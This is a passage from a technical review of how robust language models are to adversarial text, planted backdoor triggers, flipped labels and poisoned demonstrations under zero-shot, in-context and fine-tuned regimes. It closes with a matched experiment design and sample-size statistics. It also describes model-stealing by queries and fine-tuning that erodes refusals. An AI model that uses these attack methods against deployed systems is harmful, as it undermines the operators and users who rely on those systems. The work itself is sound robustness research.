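The rate rose in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 82 points. The 7B base model's low starting rate probably doesn't reflect good moral judgement, because its accuracy on the ordinary version of the test was 51.2%, close to random guessing. A model that labels almost everything morally wrong would produce both numbers. Training on mathematics may therefore have changed its default answer more than its ability to tell right from wrong. The base model also declined fewer than 0.1% of the email requests, so there were almost no refusals for training to remove.

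Tuning often made the models more sensitive to adversarial text as well. On AdvGLUE++, adversarial text reduced accuracy more after tuning in 17 of 24 comparisons for Llama-2 and five of six for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest change for Qwen was on MNLI, where training on mathematics increased the drop from 23.7 to 35.1 points.

Asante and colleagues also conclude from the size of such drops in accuracy that compression preserves robustness. But one heavily compressed model labelled only 2.4% of the clean film reviews correctly, and its accuracy rose to 6.0% on the altered ones.

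### What a claim of robustness has to specify

LoRA appears more robust than full fine-tuning to planted triggers but less robust to flipped labels. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify which behaviour is protected and at what stage the attacker acts.

| Behaviour to protect | Stage at which the threat arises | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on altered text | After training | Robust accuracy |
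| Correct labels on ordinary text | Before training, when someone flips labels | Clean accuracy, compared with a model trained on clean data |
| Correct labels when a trigger appears | Before training, when someone plants the trigger | Backdoor ASR |
| Refusal of harmful requests | During task training, even without an attacker | Refusal rate before and after training |
| Secrecy of the task data | After deployment, through queries | Share of the data identified at a fixed rate of false alarms |

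## What carries over from one regime to another

An altered review that fools a model given only an instruction often still fools it when the prompt also contains demonstrations, but a few demonstrations can make an altered instruction almost harmless. Model rankings carry over only partly from one regime to another, and the size of the drop in accuracy often doesn't carry over at all. Fine-tuned models are the hardest to compare with the rest. No study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to run adaptive attacks on the same base checkpoint and task in all three regimes.

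### The same altered text with and without demonstrations

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models in *Robustness Over Time*, and have since extended the study to GPT-4o and Qwen3. They tested each model zero-shot and with three demonstrations, altering the instruction, demonstrations and input separately and in combination.

All the altered text was fixed in advance. The altered inputs come from AdvGLUE, where one edit changes "happy" to "jovial" in a film review. The altered instructions come from attacks on other models such as T5, and one ends in the random string "5yWbBXztUY". The study therefore measures how well existing attacks transfer to each regime, but not how well either would resist a new one.

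The table gives the relative drop in accuracy for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Task | Altered instruction, zero-shot | Altered instruction, 3 demonstrations | Altered input, zero-shot | Altered input, 3 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 36.7% | 0.9% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| MNLI (does one text follow from another?) | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.3% | −3.3% |
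| QQP (duplicate questions) | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 14.7% | 4.0% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

On SST-2, the demonstrations removed nearly all the damage from altered instructions but almost none of the damage from altered inputs. Three labelled reviews probably show the model what the task is, so it hardly needs the instruction, but they don't help it read a review whose wording has changed. Even with both the instruction and the demonstrations altered, the drop was only 3.8%.

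Demonstrations don't always protect a model. For the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, altered instructions lowered accuracy on QNLI by 27.7% without demonstrations and 45.4% with them. Small differences in the table could also be due to chance. AdvGLUE's public development set has only 78 altered QQP questions, so if the results come from that set, the rise from 2.0% to 6.3% amounts to a few answers.

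The table leaves out RTE, the fifth task, because the models probably gave every question the same label. With demonstrations, GPT-3.5 and all four versions of GPT-4 each lost 0.0% from altered instructions and 19.7% from altered inputs. A model that always answers "entailment" would produce this pattern, since its accuracy depends only on how many questions have that label. The researchers limited replies to one token, which could explain the repeated label, because the other label, "not_entailment", takes several.

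Altering the text of the demonstrations had little effect on GPT-3.5, with a drop of at most 2.5% on the four tasks in the table. Yu and colleagues reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by about 90% by swapping labels. The two results don't contradict each other, because the label attacks changed a different part of the demonstrations and searched for the most damaging changes on the target model.

### Rankings

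Liu, Cong and colleagues tested ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their results can be used to check whether the most robust zero-shot model is also the most robust with demonstrations. When the ten are ranked by their drop under altered inputs, the rank correlation between the two regimes is about 0.58 on SST-2 and 0.60 on MNLI, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two orders are similar but far from identical. For example, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was third most robust on SST-2 without demonstrations and ninth with them. The sample is also small, and its models are closely related and come from one developer.

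The difference in robustness between two models can nearly vanish in another regime, even when their order stays the same. With altered instructions on SST-2, the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost 0.4% and 36.7% of their accuracy in the zero-shot setting, but 0.2% and 0.9% with demonstrations. GPT-4 lost less in both settings, but an operator who uses demonstrations would benefit very little from this robustness advantage.

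A robustness ranking for one kind of attack may also be wrong for another. Of three GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 was the least robust on classification but the best at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers. Liu, Cong and colleagues suspected that safety training had caused this trade-off, so they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 20,000 safety examples. The share of harmful requests the model refused under one attack rose from 16.9% to 86.3%, but its score on SST-2 fell from 83.8% to 52.2% zero-shot and from 80.6% to 52.4% with demonstrations. The damage carried over between these two regimes because both use the same weights and the demonstrations couldn't compensate for the change.

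### Comparisons that include fine-tuning

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on the same models, but it does not include adversarial attacks. It tests GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with a few demonstrations in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning them through their developers' services on 10,000 examples from SNLI. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper measures accuracy on SNLI and on other datasets for the same task, averaging the fine-tuned results over five seeds.

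| Model | Setting | SNLI | Harder shifted sets | Other shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Few-shot | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Few-shot | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning made both models better on SNLI and worse on the harder sets. It also reversed their ranking on the other shifted sets, where GPT-4o-mini led by 3.9 points before fine-tuning and Gemini led by 1.8 points afterward. Choosing a model by its few-shot scores may therefore not give the better model after fine-tuning.

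The definition of "harder" exaggerates the harm to GPT-4o-mini. Stacey and colleagues call a dataset harder if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which favours datasets where fine-tuning happened to go badly. But selection can't fully explain the losses, because Gemini's scores weren't used to choose the datasets and Gemini lost 11.0 points, compared with 5.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

Earlier evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning or in-context learning (ICL) generalises better. Stacey and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mosbach and colleagues in which larger models generalised better after fine-tuning on 16 examples than with 16 examples in the prompt. They also cite Lampinen and colleagues (2025), who found fine-tuning less robust than ICL on rule-like generalisations, such as reversing a learned statement. Training on 16 examples is very different from training on 10,000, which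 may explain part of the disagreement.

No comparison of this quality exists for attacks on the input. Wen and colleagues started ICL, LoRA and soft prompts from the same checkpoints, but they tested poisoned examples, privacy and model stealing. Turbal and colleagues attacked LoRA models with TextFooler and the gradient-guided A2T, but didn't test the same models with prompting alone. On political bias, attacks cut the accuracy of LoRA-tuned Gemma 2B from 70.3% to 22.6% and of LoRA-tuned GPT-2 XL from 68.3% to 32.3%. It is unknown whether Gemma would also have been more fragile than GPT-2 XL in the zero-shot setting.

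### Effective robustness

Most comparisons that cover all three regimes study distribution shift, where the test data differ naturally from the training data and nobody alters them to cause mistakes. A model that does well on its original test set usually does well on shifted data too. Researchers therefore often use *effective robustness*, the amount by which a model's score on shifted data exceeds what its original score predicts:

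$$\text{effective robustness}(F) = A_{\text{shift}}(F) - \beta\big(A_{\text{in}}(F)\big)$$

$A_{\text{in}}$ is the score on data like the training data, $A_{\text{shift}}$ is the score on shifted data, and $\beta$ is a trend fitted to a reference group, usually fully fine-tuned models. Suppose that fine-tuned models scoring 80 on the original test typically score 55 on shifted data. A prompted model that scores 80 on the original test and 62 on shifted data then has an effective robustness of $62 - 55 = 7$ points.

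*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 shifted tests, which included product reviews, news and medical articles. Zero-shot and ICL models did much better on the shifted tests than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. LoRA, prefix tuning and two kinds of adapter followed the same trend as other fine-tuned models, so freezing most of the weights had no noticeable effect on robustness. On this kind of test, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) therefore behaves like full fine-tuning rather than like prompting.

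A model with greater effective robustness doesn't necessarily give more correct answers. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model beat the best ICL model by more than ten points, but the two did about equally well on the shifted tests.

The models also differ in size and pre-training, which could explain part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B on different numbers of examples, and effective robustness fell as the number rose from 16 to 1,024. The base models were the same throughout, so this is better evidence that task training itself makes a model more specialised.

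This pattern may not hold beyond question answering. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models that need fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy also do better on shifted data. It compares zero-shot prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with a prompt on two tasks, classifying sentiment and judging whether one text follows from another. It does not test ICL or PEFT.

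Although zero-shot models had seen no task data, they did no better than the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust on average than ordinary fine-tuning, but this advantage disappeared at about 130 training examples for sentiment and 1,000 for the other task. For some pairs of datasets, there was no advantage even with the fewest examples, as when a model was trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI.

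The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest, because they compare zero-shot models with different trends. Awadalla and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on a few examples with a prompt beat the trend for full fine-tuning. A zero-shot model could therefore lie above the trend in one study and on the trend in the other, even if it behaved the same way in both. The tasks also differ, so neither study supports the general conclusion that zero-shot models are robust to distribution shift.

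### BOSS and the choice of shifted data

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many earlier tests involved hardly any distribution shift. T5-large, trained on Amazon product reviews, scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but 47.4% on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset partly made up of sentences that people wrote to fool a model.

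Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with many classification datasets, on which the best of 19 fine-tuned models scored above 90% and lost little or nothing under the shift. Other tests remain hard. Even the best model trained on SNLI fell from 91.4% to 66.7% when tested on a small diagnostic set about named entities.

Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark, BOSS, that covers sentiment, toxicity, textual inference, entity recognition and question answering. Each task has one large original dataset and three shifted ones. They chose the shifted datasets partly for their differences from one another and partly because a fine-tuned model's performance dropped most on them. They compared fine-tuned models with LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. With enough training data, fine-tuned models were clearly better on the original datasets, while large models using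 in-context learning were better on the shifted ones.

This result is partly due to how the datasets were selected. Yuan and colleagues used a fine-tuned T5-large for four of the tasks and a fine-tuned DeBERTa-large for the fifth, and preferred the datasets that lowered those models' performance most. They did not select datasets for their effect on prompted models. AdvGLUE has the same bias against fine-tuned models.

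BOSS also shows that the trend against which effective robustness is measured doesn't always exist. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, amount of data and number of trainable parameters, and plotted scores on shifted data against scores on the original data. For sentiment and entity recognition, the points lay roughly on a rising line. For question answering, the line became steeper above a certain score on the original data.

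For models trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose as accuracy on MNLI improved. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool models already trained on this task, and the lowest scores were below the 33% expected from guessing. Weak models probably scored higher than that because they hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the examples exploit. Effective robustness means little here because no single rising trend predicts a model's accuracy on ANLI.

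### What distribution shift shows about attacks

Shifted accuracy and robust accuracy are averages of different things. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the shifted one and $\mathcal{C}(x)$ the set of edits the attacker may make to $x$, then:

$$A_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbb{1}[F(x)=y], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\min_{x' \in \mathcal{C}(x)} \mathbb{1}[F(x')=y]$$

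Natural data don't depend on the classifier $F$, while an adaptive attacker chooses $x'$ because $F$ gets it wrong. Suppose every review has 1,000 acceptable rewordings and $F$ mislabels one of them. $F$ would be right on 99.9% of rewordings drawn at random, but an attacker who could try them all would fool it on every review.

Yang and colleagues measured the robustness of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B to adversarial attacks and distribution shift. They used PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++ to test attacks, and 300 product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and 100 medical cases to test shift. They ran each model without a defence, with a defence that asks the model to find and repair suspicious text, and with one that rewrites the input to resemble given examples. They then checked whether the defences that helped against attacks also helped with shift.

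They report no relation for Llama-2-7B, a negative one for Llama-2-13B and a positive one for Mixtral. For example, the repairing defence lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on PromptRobust from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised it on Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%. It raised Mixtral's accuracy on both, from 80.2% to 85.5% on PromptRobust and from 80.7% to 84.7% on Flipkart.

This is weak evidence for any of the three patterns. Each regression line is fitted to three or four set-ups per benchmark, and one entry looks like a misprint. For Llama-2-7B with rewriting, the paper reports 60.0% accuracy on the medical cases but 16.0% recall, although the two figures match for every other set-up on that test. If the regression included the 60.0% figure, this could have changed the result for that model.

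Without any defence, larger models did better on nearly everything. Mixtral came first and Llama-2-7B last on three of the four benchmarks, and on AdvGLUE++ Mixtral was almost level with Llama-2-13B. Shift results might therefore help someone guess which model will be more accurate under attack. But these scores aren't adjusted for clean accuracy, so they may only show that more capable models score higher on most tests.

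Awadalla and colleagues tested two fine-tuning methods, RXF and FreeLB, that use adversarial training to improve generalisation. Neither noticeably raised effective robustness, so training against small, deliberate perturbations doesn't necessarily help with natural distribution shift.

A third possibility is that natural shift makes a defence against attacks less effective. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites OODRobustBench, a benchmark that measures the adversarial robustness of image classifiers on shifted data. Their robustness fell considerably under shift, but the classifiers that were most robust on the original data tended to remain the most robust. It is uncertain whether text classifiers behave the same way.

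The two kinds of test also overlap more than their names suggest. BOSS includes ANLI and DynaSent as shifted data, along with AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by running automatic text attacks on toxic comments. A good score on such a set is evidence about robustness to a static attack made against another model, with the same limits as a good score on AdvGLUE.

### Why results fail to carry over

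A model computes a different function of the input in each regime, even when the base checkpoint is the same. The form of the output alone can affect robustness. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned some models to write the answer as text and others through a new output layer that marks where the answer is in the passage. The models that wrote their answers kept more of the robustness they had before training. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that two studies in which fine-tuned models generalised well had fine-tuned them with a prompt, so their results aren't directly comparable with earlier, less favourable ones from models with a new output layer.

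The regimes also differ in what an attacker can tamper with. A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples to corrupt, so a zero-shot score gives no information about poisoned demonstrations or poisoned training data. Liang and colleagues found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to a range of backdoor attacks, but a zero-shot test could not have shown this because it involves no training on task data.

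Researchers rarely have the same access to prompted and fine-tuned models. Liu, Cong and colleagues reused existing adversarial text because querying GPT models for several weeks would have cost too much. Turbal and colleagues had the weights of their LoRA models, so they could compute gradients for A2T. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 lost 38.5% of its accuracy on altered film reviews, and LoRA-tuned Gemma 2B lost about 68% on political bias. The difference might reflect the attacks, the tasks or the models as much as the regimes. Access probably matters within one regime too, since TextFooler's success rates against ICL classifiers were very different with and without queries.

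Drops in accuracy are also misleading when clean accuracy differs. In the study by Liu, Cong and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a relative drop of −634% on QNLI when they altered the instruction, the demonstrations and the input together, meaning its accuracy rose to more than seven times its clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was therefore at most 14%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The model probably failed to give usable labels on the clean prompts. Fine-tuning would have taught it the labels, so a comparison with a LoRA version would mostly measure the effect of learning them.

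Finally, studies of different regimes often use different models. The strongest models are usually closed, and their developers may allow some fine-tuning but not let users choose the method. Stacey and colleagues could submit training data for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but could not change the training process, and Gemini did not provide output probabilities. Studies of LoRA therefore use open and mostly smaller models, while many studies of prompting use GPT models.

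The choice of model can matter more than the regime. Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, on the full SNLI training set, which is more than 50 times the data Gemini had. The two scored almost the same on SNLI, at 93.1% and 92.6%, but on the harder shifted sets DeBERTa-large scored 48.4% and Gemini 65.9%. This 17.5-point gap between two fine-tuned models is larger than the 11.0 points Gemini lost in going from prompting to fine-tuning.

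## Designing an experiment that isolates the learning regime

To find out how the learning regime affects robustness, an experimenter has to keep the model, the labelled examples, the answer format and the attacker's budget the same in every regime. Researchers came close to this when they compared fine-tuning with in-context learning (ICL) under natural distribution shift. Their design would also work for attacks if the experimenter attacked each classifier separately and then tested the altered texts from each attack on the other classifiers.

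### Fair comparisons of fine-tuning and ICL

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same 16 labelled examples. Both methods used "Yes" and "No" as label words and kept the model's ordinary output layer. The paper repeated the comparison with ten draws of examples and tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words. With examples from RTE, fine-tuning averaged 12 points higher than in-context learning at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 higher at 13 billion, but 2 lower at 30 billion. The paper concludes that fine-tuning also does better at 30 billion, which these averages don't show. LoRA did about as well as training every weight.

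Earlier comparisons often tested in-context learning (ICL) on a different and much larger model than fine-tuning. According to Mosbach and colleagues, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) compares parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) of T0 with ICL on GPT-3, so its result may reflect differences between the models as much as between the methods.

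Even the comparison by Mosbach and colleagues was not fully matched. Fine-tuning used a bare question mark as its prompt, while ICL used the wording from the GPT-3 paper. For some results they also picked the training checkpoint that did best on the shifted test itself, an advantage ICL didn't have. When they picked checkpoints by accuracy on ordinary data, only the largest models did well on the shifted test.

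Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages, which ruled out any advantage from seeing the test data in pre-training. Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning at recognising new strings from the language the models had been taught, and the two methods tied on other languages. On MNLI, though, fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had also found.

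In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used nonsense words for the same reason in the tests where ICL did better, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous. The two methods didn't get quite the same data, because for the largest datasets the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. Whether ICL or fine-tuning does better depends on the task even without an attacker, so a robustness experiment on film reviews would support few conclusions about other tasks.

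### The set-up

An experiment on film reviews could go as follows:

1. Choose one instruction-tuned model with open weights as the base checkpoint $\theta_0$ for every classifier. A model without instruction tuning might fail the zero-shot task before any attack.
2. Collect reviews written after the model's training data ends, so that it can't have memorised their labels. Split them into a test set and a pool of 20,000 labelled reviews.
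3. Draw $k = 16$ reviews from the pool, eight per label. The zero-shot classifier gets none of them and the ICL classifier gets all 16 as demonstrations. One PEFT classifier trains on the same 16, and another trains on the whole pool.
4. Give every classifier the same instruction, and read its answer by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". PEFT gets no new output layer.
5. Fix the rank, learning rate and number of training steps in advance, using a different dataset. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 extra labelled examples were enough to identify good checkpoints, but that is three times as many labels as the 16 in the experiment.
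6. Run the same attack afresh on each classifier, with the same permitted edits and at most 500 queries per review. Have people check, for each classifier, whether a sample of the altered reviews still deserve their labels.

The same number of queries takes more computation in ICL than in the zero-shot setting, because with 16 demonstrations in the prompt, each ICL query processes roughly 17 times as much review text. A cap on queries suits an attacker who uses someone else's service, while a cap on computation, the measure Howe and colleagues use, suits one who runs the model privately. Ideally, the experiment would report results under both.

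The PEFT classifier trained on 16 reviews may look pointless, since nobody with 20,000 labels would use only 16. But without it, a comparison of ICL and PEFT changes two things at once: the amount of data, and whether the data go into the prompt or the weights. With $R$ as robust accuracy, the gap splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{PEFT, all}} - R_{\text{ICL}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{PEFT, all}} - R_{\text{PEFT, } k})}_{\text{more data}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{PEFT, } k} - R_{\text{ICL}})}_{\text{weights instead of prompt}}$$

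In a hypothetical example, robust accuracy is 45% for ICL, 40% for PEFT on the same 16 reviews and 55% for PEFT on the whole pool. Switching from ICL to PEFT on the same reviews lowers robust accuracy by 5 points, and the extra data then raises it by 15. Someone who ran only ICL and PEFT on the whole pool would see a 10-point gain and might wrongly credit it to weight updates.

### Trying each attack on the other regimes

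The attack on each classifier produces a set of altered reviews, which the experimenter can then give to the other classifiers. If $x_i^{(s)}$ is review $i$ after an attack on classifier $s$, the robust accuracy of classifier $t$ on those reviews is:

$$R_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[F_t(x_i^{(s)}) = y_i\big]$$

All the numbers in this table are invented. PEFT means training on the 16 shared reviews.

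| Attack built against | Accuracy of zero-shot | Accuracy of ICL | Accuracy of PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Zero-shot | **50%** | 62% | 74% |
| ICL | 60% | **45%** | 72% |
| PEFT | 76% | 78% | **40%** |

The bold diagonal shows the adaptive results, where zero-shot is the most robust and PEFT the least. The zero-shot row shows the results that a static test set built against the zero-shot classifier would give. There the order is reversed, with PEFT scoring 74%, ICL 62% and zero-shot 50%. An evaluator who had only that row would choose PEFT, even though it is the least robust to adaptive attacks.

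The other cells show which classifiers share weaknesses. Attacks designed for zero-shot also damage ICL considerably, and vice versa, but both do much less damage to PEFT. In this invented case, training has changed which edits fool the model but hasn't made it harder to fool.

The columns can also be used to check the attack. A classifier should do worst against the attack built for it, so the bold number should be the lowest in its column. If texts altered to fool another classifier lower its accuracy further, the adaptive attack must have missed edits that would have worked, and the bold number overstates robustness. The experimenter could then run a stronger search, or count a review as correctly classified only if the classifier gets all three altered versions right.

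Two features of attacks like TextFooler would distort the off-diagonal cells. They skip reviews that the classifier already gets wrong, so 12% of the reviews in the zero-shot row would be unaltered. They also stop as soon as the label changes, so the resulting text only just fools its target and may not fool any other classifier. Attacking every review and using the whole edit budget would make the transfer tests fairer.

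### How many reviews

Suppose the experimenter wants to tell the 50% of zero-shot from the 45% of ICL. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real one. If each classifier gets its own random set of reviews, the number needed per classifier is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.025} + z_{0.20})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.25 + 0.2475)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

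The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula is a special case of one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), where the two sets of scores are uncorrelated.

Using the same reviews for both classifiers reduces the number. Some reviews are easy for every classifier and others are hard for all of them, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the experimenter compares the answers review by review. Only the share of reviews $d$ on which exactly one classifier is right contributes to the noise:

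$$n \approx \frac{(z_{0.025} + z_{0.20})^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}, \qquad \delta = p_1 - p_2$$

| Share of reviews where only one is right | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated mistakes) | 1,560 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

The 50% row reproduces the unpaired result. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the possible range for $d$ in medical tests, and the equivalent range here would be 5% to 50%. A pilot with a few hundred reviews would narrow that range. Pairing may help less in this experiment than in ordinary evaluations, because each classifier gets a differently altered version of the review.

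The matching significance test is McNemar's. If $n_{10}$ reviews are right only for zero-shot and $n_{01}$ only for ICL, it computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}}$$

and treats values above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that this version detects real differences more often than the "exact conditional" one.

A test set that is too small can hide real differences and exaggerate the ones it detects. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated two models that differ by two points and agree on 90% of items. With 500 items, they detected the difference only about a quarter of the time, and when they did, the measured gap was on average 1.9 times the true one. AdvGLUE's public film-review subset has 148 items. By the paired formula with $d$ = 20%, that is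 enough to reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in calculating the sample size for a paired comparison, which is taking the size for a single group from a calculator and then reducing it to account for pairing. In the paper's example, the correct sample size is about 1,028 items, and the mistake gives half that number.

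Even a correct sample-size calculation gives only a minimum. Comparing all four classifiers with one another takes six tests, and dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the number of reviews needed from 620 to about 960. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public model comparison with this correction and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou et al., 2024) found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same groups of items. Reweighting the items to allow for this moved some models up to five places in a ranking of 14. For example, ten reviews of the same film probably provide less information about a model than ten reviews of different films.

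### Instructions, demonstration sets and training seeds

A result from one instruction, one draw of 16 reviews and one training seed applies only to the three or four classifiers tested. To draw conclusions about the regimes, the experimenter has to repeat the experiment with other instructions, draws and seeds. Mosbach and colleagues combined ten draws of examples with up to three prompt patterns, for 30 runs per method, and still found high variance in both fine-tuning and ICL.

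ICL and the smaller PEFT classifier should share each draw, so that an unlucky set of 16 reviews affects both. If the gap between them varies from draw to draw with standard deviation $\tau$, then with $S$ draws and $N$ reviews the standard error of the average gap is at most about:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{d - \delta^2}{N}}$$

More reviews shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 5 points and there are three draws, the first term alone gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so a 5-point gap would not be significant however many reviews were used. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take at least eight draws. A $\tau$ of 5 points is a reasonable assumption, since the clean accuracy of Yu and colleagues' ICL classifier varied by 3 to 13 points between draws.

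Ten draws tested on 620 reviews produce 6,200 answers, but treating these as independent would make the error bars too narrow because each review is used ten times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, in which one question has several paraphrases, by resampling whole questions. Here the experimenter would resample both whole reviews and whole draws.

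*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise in the model's answers. Comparing label probabilities removes the second kind, because the model doesn't sample an answer.

Thirty ICL runs on 620 reviews, with up to 500 queries per review in each run, could take 9.3 million queries. If that is too many, it would be better to use fewer instructions than to attack only the run with the best clean accuracy.

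The mean over runs should be the main result when measuring how a regime usually behaves. The worst run matters more to an operator who can't test a prompt before using it, or who expects an attacker to influence the choice of demonstrations. But the worst result tends to fall as the number of runs grows. If robust accuracy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the worst of three runs is on average about 4 points below the mean, and the worst of 30 about 10 points below. Zero-shot has no demonstration draws or training seeds to vary, so it would probably have fewer runs, which would make its worst case look better. A fair comparison of worst cases needs the same number of runs in each regime. Howe and colleagues report the median of at least three seeds with the lowest and highest results, which is a reasonable compromise when runs are few.

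### What the design can't equalise

The matched attack can change only the input and the instruction, because only ICL uses demonstrations and only fine-tuning uses training data.

The shared draw of 16 reviews allows a partial comparison of attacks on the labelled examples. The experimenter could flip four of the labels, use the 16 reviews both in the ICL prompt and to train the smaller PEFT classifier, and compare how much performance drops in each case. This would test whether mislabelled examples do more harm in the prompt or as training data. It would be weak evidence about PEFT on 20,000 reviews, where four wrong labels are a tiny share.

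Computation also cannot be matched fully. Ghosh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training and ICL takes a lot at every use, so which takes more overall depends on how many texts the classifier will handle.

### Matched or realistic threat models

A serious objection to giving every regime the same attacker is that real classifiers face different ones. A spammer may be able to compute gradients for a zero-shot filter but not for one with private LoRA weights, and can submit false reports to an ICL filter that takes its demonstrations from users. On this view, each regime should be tested against the attacks its operator should expect, because no operator needs to know how the regimes compare under a matched attack budget.

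The choice of what the attacker can access can reverse the ranking, and each ranking is correct for its attacker. If the attacker has the base checkpoint and the instruction, but not the demonstrations or the trained weights, the relevant results are in the zero-shot row of the invented table, where PEFT is the most robust at 74%. If the attacker has full access to each classifier, PEFT is the least robust at 40%.

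A realistic test should also include the rest of the system. Gupta and colleagues include a detector in their stricter attack success rate. They also report how often it flags genuine text (6.6% of the time on MNLI), since a detector that flagged everything would stop every attack but make the system useless.

The matched design is right for claims about cause, such as "updating the weights makes a model more fragile". A realistic test can't support them, because the PEFT classifier's 74% comes partly from keeping its weights secret. The realistic test is right for an operator choosing between finished systems, as long as the assumptions about access hold. They may not hold for long, because Wen and colleagues needed only 1,000 queries to train a copy that usually agreed with the original classifier. An operator who expects the weights to leak should plan for 40% rather than 74%.
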